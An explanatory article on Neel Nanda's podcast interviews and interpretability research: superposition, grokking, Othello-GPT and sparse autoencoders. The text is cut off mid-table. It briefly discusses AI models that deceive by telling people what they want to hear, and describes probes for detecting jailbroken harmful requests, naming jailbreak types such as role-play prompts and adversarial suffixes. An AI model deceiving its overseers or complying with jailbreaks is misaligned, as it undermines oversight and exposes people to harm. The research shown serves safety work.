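# Neel Nanda's Machine Learning Street Talk interviews and his changing view of interpretability

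## Neel Nanda, the two interviews and the ideas they assume

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal numbers to learn how it produces its outputs. In most checks on an AI system, a tester instead types something in and judges only the response.

In 2023 and 2024, Nanda gave two interviews, together lasting almost eight hours, to Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe's podcast on AI research. They took place during a longer change in his view of interpretability. He first hoped that researchers could understand neural networks almost completely. He now works with partial understanding and judges it by whether it helps with particular safety problems. Both interviews use a few technical ideas that need explaining before the research makes sense.

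### Nanda's career

Nanda finished a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020 and then took several research internships, one of them with Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2023). He next worked with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic on a research agenda called Transformer Circuits. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and the group wanted to work out, part by part, what it computes.

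By February 2023 Nanda had left Anthropic. Filan introduced him that month as an independent researcher who was also writing material to help newcomers enter the field, and the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes him the same way. He was at DeepMind by June and was running its interpretability team by the end of 2024.

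Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, credited Nanda as one of a handful of people who turned mechanistic interpretability from a small effort into a field with hundreds of contributors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote with many others, surveys what the field has yet to solve.

### The two interviews

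The earlier conversation came out on 18 June 2023 and runs for 4 hours 10 minutes. Scarfe and Nanda talk while walking outdoors for about twenty minutes, then move to a studio. According to the contents list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Neel Nanda* (2023), they spend nearly fifty minutes on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The last fifty minutes are about superintelligence and existential risk.

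The later interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Neel Nanda* (2024), came out on 7 December 2024 and lasts 3 hours 42 minutes. (The podcast directory Metacast lists it as an hour longer, but the last chapter in Metacast's contents list begins at 3 hours 37 minutes.) Like the earlier one, it opens with an outdoor conversation, followed by a long main interview. About half the recording is under headings about sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

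Machine Learning Street Talk's episode list from late September 2025 to August 2026 includes no third interview with Nanda. He explained his change of mind most clearly outside the podcast, from 2025 on, above all in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with seven colleagues.

### Why a visible network can still be opaque

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that begins by turning text into lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input are called activations.

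Nothing here is secret to a person who has a copy of the model. Anyone can download the roughly 32 billion weights of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and print every activation it computes for a given sentence. The trouble is that the numbers come without labels. Take a unit that receives two earlier numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs

max(0, 0.8*x* − 1.3*y* + 0.2).

It is easy to check that if *x* is 2 and *y* is 1, the output is 0.5. But the formula doesn't show whether the unit responds to French, to sarcasm, or to something nobody has a word for. That depends on what later layers do with the 0.5 and on what *x* and *y* stand for, which in turn depends on earlier numbers.

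A language model, unlike ordinary software, has no programmer who could explain how it works. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, and then an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model predicts its training text better. Nanda says that people "grow" AI models rather than design them, a description Wiblin took up in an interview for 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 conversation with Scarfe, Nanda compared the result to having programs that do things no human programmer knows how to write.

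Reverse-engineering such a thing means recovering the method from the numbers. The standard comparison is with compiled software. A compiler turns readable source code into a binary, a string of machine instructions that behaves the same way but has usually lost the names and comments. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from the binary to the source. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Anthropic paper that Nanda co-wrote, defined mechanistic interpretability through this comparison, in a passage that testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Nanda used the comparison again in a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, but said more cautiously that the engineer tries to "at least partially" recover the source.

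The comparison makes the task look somewhat easier than it is. An engineer's reconstruction of a compiled program can be checked against the source code somebody wrote, but a trained network has no original to compare with. A researcher can tell a neat story about some set of weights and be wrong, which is why Nanda, in the same talk, said that part of the job was to reach a rigorous understanding "without tricking ourselves".

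Interpretability research assumes that there is something to find inside a model. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, another interview from 2023, Nanda called this a bold hypothesis, held against a machine-learning establishment that regarded these models as inscrutable. Full success would mean breaking the network into components a person can interpret, then describing how they interact to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes this as the goal of Anthropic's team for most of its history. The aim of reverse-engineering a network completely, or nearly so, is usually called ambitious interpretability.

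### Neurons and features

To break a network into components, researchers have to know what the components are. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single unit that outputs one number, like the one in the formula above. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could label the neurons one by one and read the network like a wiring diagram.

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore came to distinguish a neuron, which is a component of the network, from a feature, which is a concept the network represents. A feature is often not a single neuron but a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' values.

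A hypothetical network with just two neurons, A and B, is enough to show the difference. If we plot A's activation on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, each text the network reads becomes a point. In this example, French text moves the point one step right and one step up, while computer code moves it one step right and one step down.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | French: (A + B)/2 | Code: (A − B)/2 |
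|---|---|---|---|---|
| A French novel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A program with English comments | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A program with French comments | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An English weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who studies neuron A alone finds that it fires for both novels and software, and can't tell what it represents. Neuron B is even harder to interpret, because it reads zero for both the French-commented program and the weather report. But the upward diagonal, which adds the two neurons, measures only French, and the downward diagonal measures only code. The network represents French and code separately, but along these diagonals, so a researcher who looks at one neuron at a time misses them.

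This kind of muddle is mild. There are two concepts and two neurons, so turning the axes by 45 degrees puts everything right.

### Superposition

If the same two neurons also have to represent a third concept, say cooking, the three concepts have to share the space, because two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. The most even arrangement puts the concepts' directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. To read how much of a concept is present, the network measures how far the point lies along that concept's direction.

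A text only about cooking then gives a reading of 1 for cooking and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network replaces negative readings with zero, it gets the right answer. A French recipe gives 0.5 for French, 0.5 for cooking and −1 for code, so the positive readings are weaker but the answer is still correct. A French cookery program involves all three, so the three steps cancel exactly, the point lands on zero, and the network cannot tell this text from one that involves none of them.

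So the scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is probably true of most concepts. It works better in larger spaces, because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles and barely interfere with one another. A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons could gain a lot by accepting a little interference. This is called superposition, and it would mean that each neuron helps represent many unrelated features. Rotating the axes can't give each feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

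In the 2023 interview, by Machine Learning Street Talk's account, Nanda ranked superposition among the biggest open problems in interpretability because it keeps researchers from dividing a network into individual units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls two measurements from that year that gave good reason for worry. Anthropic researchers scored how well a human rater could explain the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

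Nanda and Scarfe treated superposition as a serious obstacle in both conversations, and the sparse autoencoders discussed in the later one were an attempt to get around it. That premise has been in dispute since October 2026. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the image-network circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and argues that the field misread that circuit. The network's last layer had looked almost wholly uninterpretable, but with later improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A second job that looks unrelated has often developed from the first. For example, one neuron that began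 by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

Nanda objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, so much of the disagreement may be about definitions.

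Two papers from November 2026 report results that support Cammarata's side, though only one of them comes from outside Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons can be described concisely and their firing predicted. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels, so it seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But it adds the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist.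 Some of the evidence for polysemantic neurons therefore came from looking only at their inputs, though how much is still an open question.

### Circuits

In this kind of explanation, researchers use features to describe what a model represents and circuits to describe how it computes. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

The best-known example in language models, and one that Scarfe and Nanda discussed both times, involves induction heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from one place in a text to another. Suppose the name "Marie Dupont" appears early in a story and the model has just read "Marie" again. Two heads cooperate to predict the surname:

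1. At the position of "Dupont", an earlier head has recorded which word came just before, namely "Marie".
2. At the second "Marie", the induction head searches the text for a position whose record matches the current word. It finds "Dupont" and raises the probability that "Dupont" comes next.

The heads pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. The mechanism doesn't rely on stored facts about the Duponts, and it works even for names that weren't in the model's training data. Nanda told Scarfe in 2023 that such heads seem crucial to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input text.

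A diagram like this could be plausible but wrong, so researchers test it by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, here the same story with the surname Dupont or Lambert for Marie. They copy the activations of one component from the Lambert run into the Dupont run. If the model now predicts "Lambert", that component carries the surname. If nothing changes, the proposed circuit is probably wrong, or some other part of the network does the same work in parallel.

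Superposition also makes circuits harder to find, because a circuit diagram is of little use when nobody knows what its parts represent. Even so, Nanda thought in 2023 that ambitious interpretability was possible. As an example, he told Scarfe about a small network whose entire method for modular addition he had worked out. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2.

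## The 2023 interview: grokking, Othello-GPT and the case for ambition

Nanda's optimism in the 2023 interview was conditional. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's description of the episode, he said the field had to start small, build rigorous foundations and not assume that its theories matched reality.

He was just as wary of theory when discussing existential risk. He thought nobody understood the models well enough to say confidently whether they would be dangerous. He thought models could probably have goals, in the sense of carrying out long-term plans towards some objective. Developers had no technique for building in a particular goal, so a model would have to pick up any goals during training. He wanted researchers to have standards for calling a system safe before anyone deployed it.

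A few months later, the host of The Inside View read some of these positions back to Nanda, who expanded on them. He said interpretability researchers have to believe that real understanding is possible and also keep trying to break their own explanations. He thought machine learning's habit of chasing benchmark scores was the wrong mindset for this work. When the host asked how far interpretability could go with the models of the time, Nanda guessed that researchers could in theory answer most reasonable questions about why GPT-4 did something, and that their own lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than anything about the model.

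Nanda's main safety argument for this ambition was about deception. A capable model that has learned to tell people what they want to hear may behave exactly like a trustworthy one. Only the algorithm inside would differ, so he expected that looking inside would eventually be the only way to tell them apart. This would work only if researchers can recover a network's algorithm, and his best evidence that they can came from the small network that did modular addition.

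### How a small network learned to add

Grokking is a network's late jump from memorising its training examples to solving ones it has never seen. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and nobody knew why it happened. Nanda thought the tiny networks and clean tasks made this an obvious place to try reverse-engineering.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, about 3,800, for 40,000 passes. It soon got every training question right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose sharply to nearly 100%.

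The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the final angle corresponds to the remainder.

Modulo 7, for example, the circle has seven equal steps. To add 5 and 4, go five steps round and then four more. That makes nine steps, which is one full turn and two steps, so the answer is 2. The network has to choose among all the possible answers, so it gives each candidate *c* a score:

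cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7)

A cosine equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Among the seven candidates, that happens only at *c* = 2.

| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The real network computes these scores in three steps:

1. A lookup table at the input converts each number into the sine and cosine of its angle.
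2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values using the school identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its counterpart for sines. This gives the sine and cosine of the total angle.
3. The output weights rotate the total back by each candidate's angle, which gives the candidate's score.

Nanda told The Inside View that the network's discovery of trigonometry, which had amazed people, was less impressive than it sounded, because the network only sees 113 different inputs and so only has to memorise 113 values of each wave. He was surprised that training led the network to use the waves at all.

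A single circle separates the answers modulo 113 too weakly. Neighbouring answers are about 3 degrees apart, so the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn. An answer that is too large by eight still scores 0.998 at that frequency, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35. Only the right answer scores 1 at all five frequencies, so its total is clearly the highest when the network adds up the scores.

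### Testing the explanation

An explanation this tidy could easily be wishful thinking, so Nanda and colleagues tested it in several ways. They first examined the weights connecting the neurons to the outputs. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error under 0.55% of their overall size.

They then fitted a simple formula, using sines and cosines of a single frequency, to the activity of each of the 512 neurons. For 433 neurons, the formula explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3% and didn't change its accuracy.

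The most convincing test was to delete parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies seriously damaged the network's performance, but keeping only those five cut its loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out were, on balance, hurting performance.

The researchers say they "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm. That is fair for the part of the network that carries out the computation, though 79 neurons did not meet the 85% mark. Nanda told The Inside View that he had started without knowing what the algorithm would be, and that the result showed the ambitious agenda was at least remotely possible. In a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, he used the same study to make that case to a sceptical audience.

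### What happened during training

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could trace how it developed. At each stage of training, they deleted the five frequencies from the network's outputs and checked how well it did on the training questions. The deletion would barely affect a network that had memorised the answers, but would make one that relied on the circles fail.

| Phase | Passes through the training data | What changed inside | Performance on unseen questions |
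|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network stored the training answers and did not use the five frequencies | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | It came to rely more and more on the circles | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | It shed the memorised answers | Rose suddenly |

The network had therefore built its general method well before its test results improved. Until the cleanup, leftover memorisation spoiled its answers to new questions. Nanda called grokking an illusion because the apparently sudden learning is gradual learning followed by a sudden cleanup.

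Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The circular method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the penalty gradually favours it. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. When they gave a network enough training examples, the delay disappeared.

This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also develop before it shows in a model's behaviour, and measurements like these could give early warning. But the researchers had to know the finished algorithm before they could look for early signs of it. They acknowledged that their measures applied only to small networks on this one task, that the analysis had taken a lot of manual work, and that they could not predict when a jump would come.

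Later work on similar arithmetic proved more difficult. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that changing the training settings can lead a network to a qualitatively different method for the same addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Nanda and two co-authors extended the algorithm to other mathematical operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling five objects. They found that networks with different random starting points learned different versions of it. By the time of the Inside View interview, other researchers had published a rebuttal. Nanda hadn't read it yet, and said he might have misunderstood the algorithm.

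Multiplication took even longer to understand. Nanda said in 2023 that his algorithm covered it, but other researchers who looked for the waves found a mix of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to their method, which suited addition. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and when the numbers are ordered by a modular version of the logarithm, a few clean frequencies appear.

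### A board inside Othello-GPT

Nanda and Scarfe spent nearly half an hour of the 2023 interview on whether language models learn world models (internal representations of whatever produces the text they process) or only pick up statistical patterns in the words. A board game offers a way to test this, because the "world" is just the position on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move traps a line of the opponent's discs and flips them, so it can change colours far from where the new disc lands. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. The model's top choice for the next move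 was illegal 0.01% of the time.

To check that the model hadn't simply memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board in the model's activations. A linear probe, a classifier that takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7%.

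That bothered Nanda. Like many in the field, he worked from the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks generally represent features as directions. If it's true, a weighted sum of the activations should be enough to recover a feature, and researchers can trace which components contributed to it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda wrote that a truly nonlinear representation of the board would have made him notably more pessimistic about interpretability. He also distrusted powerful probes, because a strong enough one could compute the board from the list of moves even if the model had not.

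He found the answer over a weekend. One neuron responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered ones. The model predicts moves for both players, so it represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.

This explains why the linear probes had failed. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, so its signal reverses after every move. In a probe for "black" across the whole game, the signals from black's turns and white's turns cancel out.

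With the new labels, the linear probe identified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for a linear probe using the colour labels (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). Nanda recounts that Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both the original study and this one, had expected a nonlinear one.

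### What the interventions show

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They tried 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that can't. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position in the first set and 0.06 in the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edits.

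Nanda and colleagues got the same effect far more simply, by adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position when they flipped a disc, and 0.02 when they erased one with the "empty" direction.

Together these results are strong evidence that the model uses its internal board to choose moves. The results from impossible positions are especially convincing, because the model can't have seen those positions in training. It must have applied something close to the rules of Othello to a board the researchers had made up.

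The board representation was an important mechanism, but it didn't explain everything the model did, even though the model was built for a single board game. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has shortcuts for the endgame, when most of the empty squares are legal moves anyway.

Nanda took this as proof that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence can produce a world model, but not as proof that chatbots have one. The board seems to take up about 128 of the 512 dimensions in Othello-GPT's residual stream. That is worthwhile for a model whose only job is to find legal moves, but a general language model could often use a method that needs less capacity. To move a chess piece, for instance, it could look up where the text last mentioned that piece.

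One of the original results fits this view. Othello-GPT's internal board was less accurate when the model learned from expert games, where predicting the next move takes more than knowing the rules. But that version also had far fewer games to learn from, which could also explain the lower accuracy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the search to several other language models, but it also used Othello games, so it doesn't show what models do with ordinary text.

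### Do toy results carry over?

In both studies, the researchers knew the correct answers. They could check the addition network on every possible question, and they could use a short program to compute the true state of every square in millions of Othello games. Researchers who study language models have no comparable record of what a model represents.

A failed probe is hard to interpret. When linear probes couldn't find the Othello board, the nonlinear probe's success suggested that the model did represent it, and Nanda went on to find better labels. If a probe for deception fails in a language model, the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels, or the model may not represent deception at all.

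The toy models are also trained on narrow tasks. Nanda pointed out that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its task requires, while a language model always has less than it could use. Training therefore pushes a language model much harder to represent features in superposition. Superposition is likely to be what makes real models hardest to understand, and the toy models probably have less of it.

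Nanda accepted much of this in 2023. He wrote that his grokking work was "just not very relevant to LLMs", and complained to The Inside View about people who build elegant theories on toy models and never check them on real ones. But he argued that some toy models are better stand-ins than others. Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence and has to handle many interacting subtasks, so he thought it a plausible bet that studying it would teach researchers something general. He was also less worried about model size than about basic understanding. If researchers could learn to interpret a four-layer model really well, he expected they could speed up and automate their methods for larger ones.

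Nanda's best evidence that findings from small models carry over to larger ones was the induction heads that he and his Anthropic colleagues had found in a two-layer model. They then found these heads in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion weights, and Nanda later saw them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion. He told AXRP in February 2023 that this was the main data on the question, which was otherwise open.

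Induction heads are a real success, but they are a favourable case because the two-layer model consisted only of attention heads. About two-thirds of an ordinary transformer's weights are in its layers of neurons, and Nanda wrote in the Othello post that he didn't know of a single satisfying explanation of a language-model circuit involving those layers. The 2023 evidence made full understanding of a large model conceivable, but came nowhere near showing that anyone could achieve it.

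Nanda described the ambitious programme as a bet that might fail completely, and told The Inside View's listeners not to count on it. He contrasted it with work by the researcher Collin Burns, who had used a simple probe to try to detect when a model was lying. Nanda said that nobody could explain in detail how the probe worked and that it was far from foolproof. But he said it needed few resources, was easy to scale and seemed to pick up something real, and that it would be embarrassing not to have tried it.

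## The 2024 interview: sparse autoencoders and the tests that followed

When Nanda returned to Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2024, interpretability researchers' favourite method for getting around superposition was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Two groups had shown in 2023 that SAEs could pull recognisable concepts out of a language model's activations. One group, at Anthropic, found three features for Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, even in a tiny one-layer model. One feature responded to Base64 that encoded ordinary text rather than random characters. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he would not have expected any of this, and that SAEs became a bit of a craze for most of 2024.

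Part of the appeal of SAEs was that researchers didn't have to know what they were looking for. To train a linear probe like the ones in the Othello study, someone has to choose a concept and collect labelled examples of it. An SAE learns its features from the activations alone, and researchers then work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

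An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the model's activations at one point, a list of numbers *x*, and computes a value for every feature on a much longer list:

*f* = max(0, *Ex* + *b*)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its value:

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss with two parts:

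loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets how strongly. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the values and lengthen the directions to avoid the penalty without using fewer features.

The earlier example of French, code and cooking sharing two neurons shows how the penalty works. Suppose cooking lies along the direction (1, 0), French along (−0.5, 0.87) and code along (−0.5, −0.87), and the activation is (2, 0). Two units of cooking reconstruct it exactly. So do three units of cooking, one of French and one of code, because the extra parts cancel. At 0.1 per unit, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

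The charge also distorts the answer. If the cooking feature has the value *a*, the loss is

(2 − *a*)² + 0.1*a*

At *a* = 2 this comes to 0.2. The minimum is 0.1975, at *a* = 1.95, so the SAE underestimates how much cooking there is. Researchers call this shrinkage. A larger penalty makes it worse, and at 1 per unit the best value of *a* falls to 1.5.

Later designs control the number of active features without penalizing their size. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so with *k* = 1 the example gives exactly 2. A JumpReLU SAE has a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Nanda's team trained their JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active features, as they explain in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. In the example, shrinking the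 cooking feature from 2 to 1.95 would therefore not reduce the penalty. Training works by following slopes, but a count changes in jumps, so the team used an approximate slope near each threshold.

Neither design guarantees features that a person can understand. Both produce some features that are active on a large share of text and often seem meaningless. Controlling the average number of active features cannot prevent this, because a few features that are almost always active and many that almost never are can give the same average as a more even spread.

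The loss itself has a deeper problem. Researchers wanted interpretable features but had no mathematical definition of interpretability, so they used sparsity as a stand-in. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of the word "elephant". A model might represent both that the word is "elephant" and that it starts with E. The loss penalizes two active features more than one, so training can fold the information about the first letter into the elephant feature. That leaves a feature for words that start with E, except "elephant" and perhaps ten others. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, reduces this problem, called feature absorption, by adding constraints that stop the SAE from becoming quite so sparse.

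An SAE's list of features is also incomplete. Nanda said a typical SAE has about 100,000 features and the largest he had seen had 12 or 16 million, but even the largest missed things.

### The conversation in December 2024

Machine Learning Street Talk's contents list for the episode allots 37 minutes to the architecture and mathematics of SAEs and another ten to their "core challenges and solutions". It then lists TopK and other activation functions, the use of SAEs in finding circuits, and more than half an hour on how SAEs behave as they get larger. A late chapter covers the computing power and storage they need.

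Earlier, Scarfe and Nanda discuss steering, changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Their example is Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration by Anthropic, whose researchers had found an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model and amplified it. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* describes how the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and even identified itself as the bridge. Nanda later recalled a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs whose ingredients included the bridge and a mile of Pacific beach.

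The demonstration showed that the feature affected what the model wrote and didn't just happen to match certain texts, but it didn't show how often the method would work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that no one could tell from this one success whether a Statue of Liberty Claude was also possible.

Other chapters cover hallucinations and "knowledge boundaries", meaning whether a model registers that it knows a given person or thing. Nothing in the chapter titles or the episode's description suggests that Nanda was giving up on SAEs.

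His team had put a lot of work into SAEs. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers said their two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Later that year they released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs for Google's open model Gemma 2, so that outside researchers wouldn't have to pay to train their own. By Nanda's estimate, the project used about 20 petabytes of storage and as much computing power as training GPT-3, a huge amount for an interpretability project.

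In the same month as the podcast, Nanda (2024) gave a talk called *Sparse Autoencoders* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He set out to assess how well the method worked and what its biggest problems were, so he was publicly treating the value of SAEs as an open question about three months before his team published its negative results.

### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

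The usual measurements couldn't settle that question. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much of the model's performance remains. But Nanda said he didn't know how to interpret a figure such as 90%, because nobody knows whether detecting deception would require 90% or 99%.

Smith and colleagues therefore chose a downstream task, meaning a practical problem that people would care about even if they had never heard of interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs could eventually help with something as hard as finding deception, SAEs should already make some easier task possible or improve on existing methods for one.

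The task was to detect harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers labelled a request as harmful even when the jailbreak worked. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question.

They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and kept another 1,014 similar ones for checking. The final test used 3,850 examples from different datasets, with different tricks. It mattered most because a detector that recognises only old jailbreaks is of little use against new ones. The training set included, for example, an adversarial suffix, several role-playing prompts and requests for a word count, while the final test used two other jailbreaks and requests for the text in capitals.

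The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should pick up fewer of them.

Instead, the ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and checking examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

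The SAE reconstructions lost some useful information. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations, scores fell by no more than 0.0024 on familiar examples, but on unfamiliar ones they fell by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 with the chat-trained version.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. A reader of the post argued that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the human labels, and that the SAE might have captured the model's concept correctly. If so, the SAE would be useful for understanding the model but less useful for blocking harmful requests.

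When Wiblin described the probe on the 80,000 Hours podcast as detecting harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time, Nanda replied that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detected harm in the user's request and had not caught a model with harmful plans of its own. Nanda added that people had spent a lot of effort on breaking models' refusals and almost none on breaking probes, so nobody knew how well probes would withstand attacks.

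An AUROC of 0.999 also doesn't mean that a probe catches 99.9% of harmful requests. Even a probe that did, and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, would raise about ten false alarms for every real case if one request in 10,000 were harmful. The result is still encouraging for probes, because it suggests that a jailbroken model can go along with a request while representing it as harmful, and that a probe can detect this with very little compute.

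### More tests, and better baselines

A single task could easily have been a bad choice for testing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one statement followed logically from another.

The researchers wanted to know what a working engineer would gain from having SAEs available. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations, picked the one that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates, which they compared to adding an arrow to a quiver, and repeated the process. This design prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs, picking the one with the best test score and concluding that SAEs are better.

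With plenty of clean data, the selection process chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because an SAE loses some information and a standard classifier can learn well from that much data. The researchers had hoped SAE probes would do better under difficult conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
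|---|---|---|
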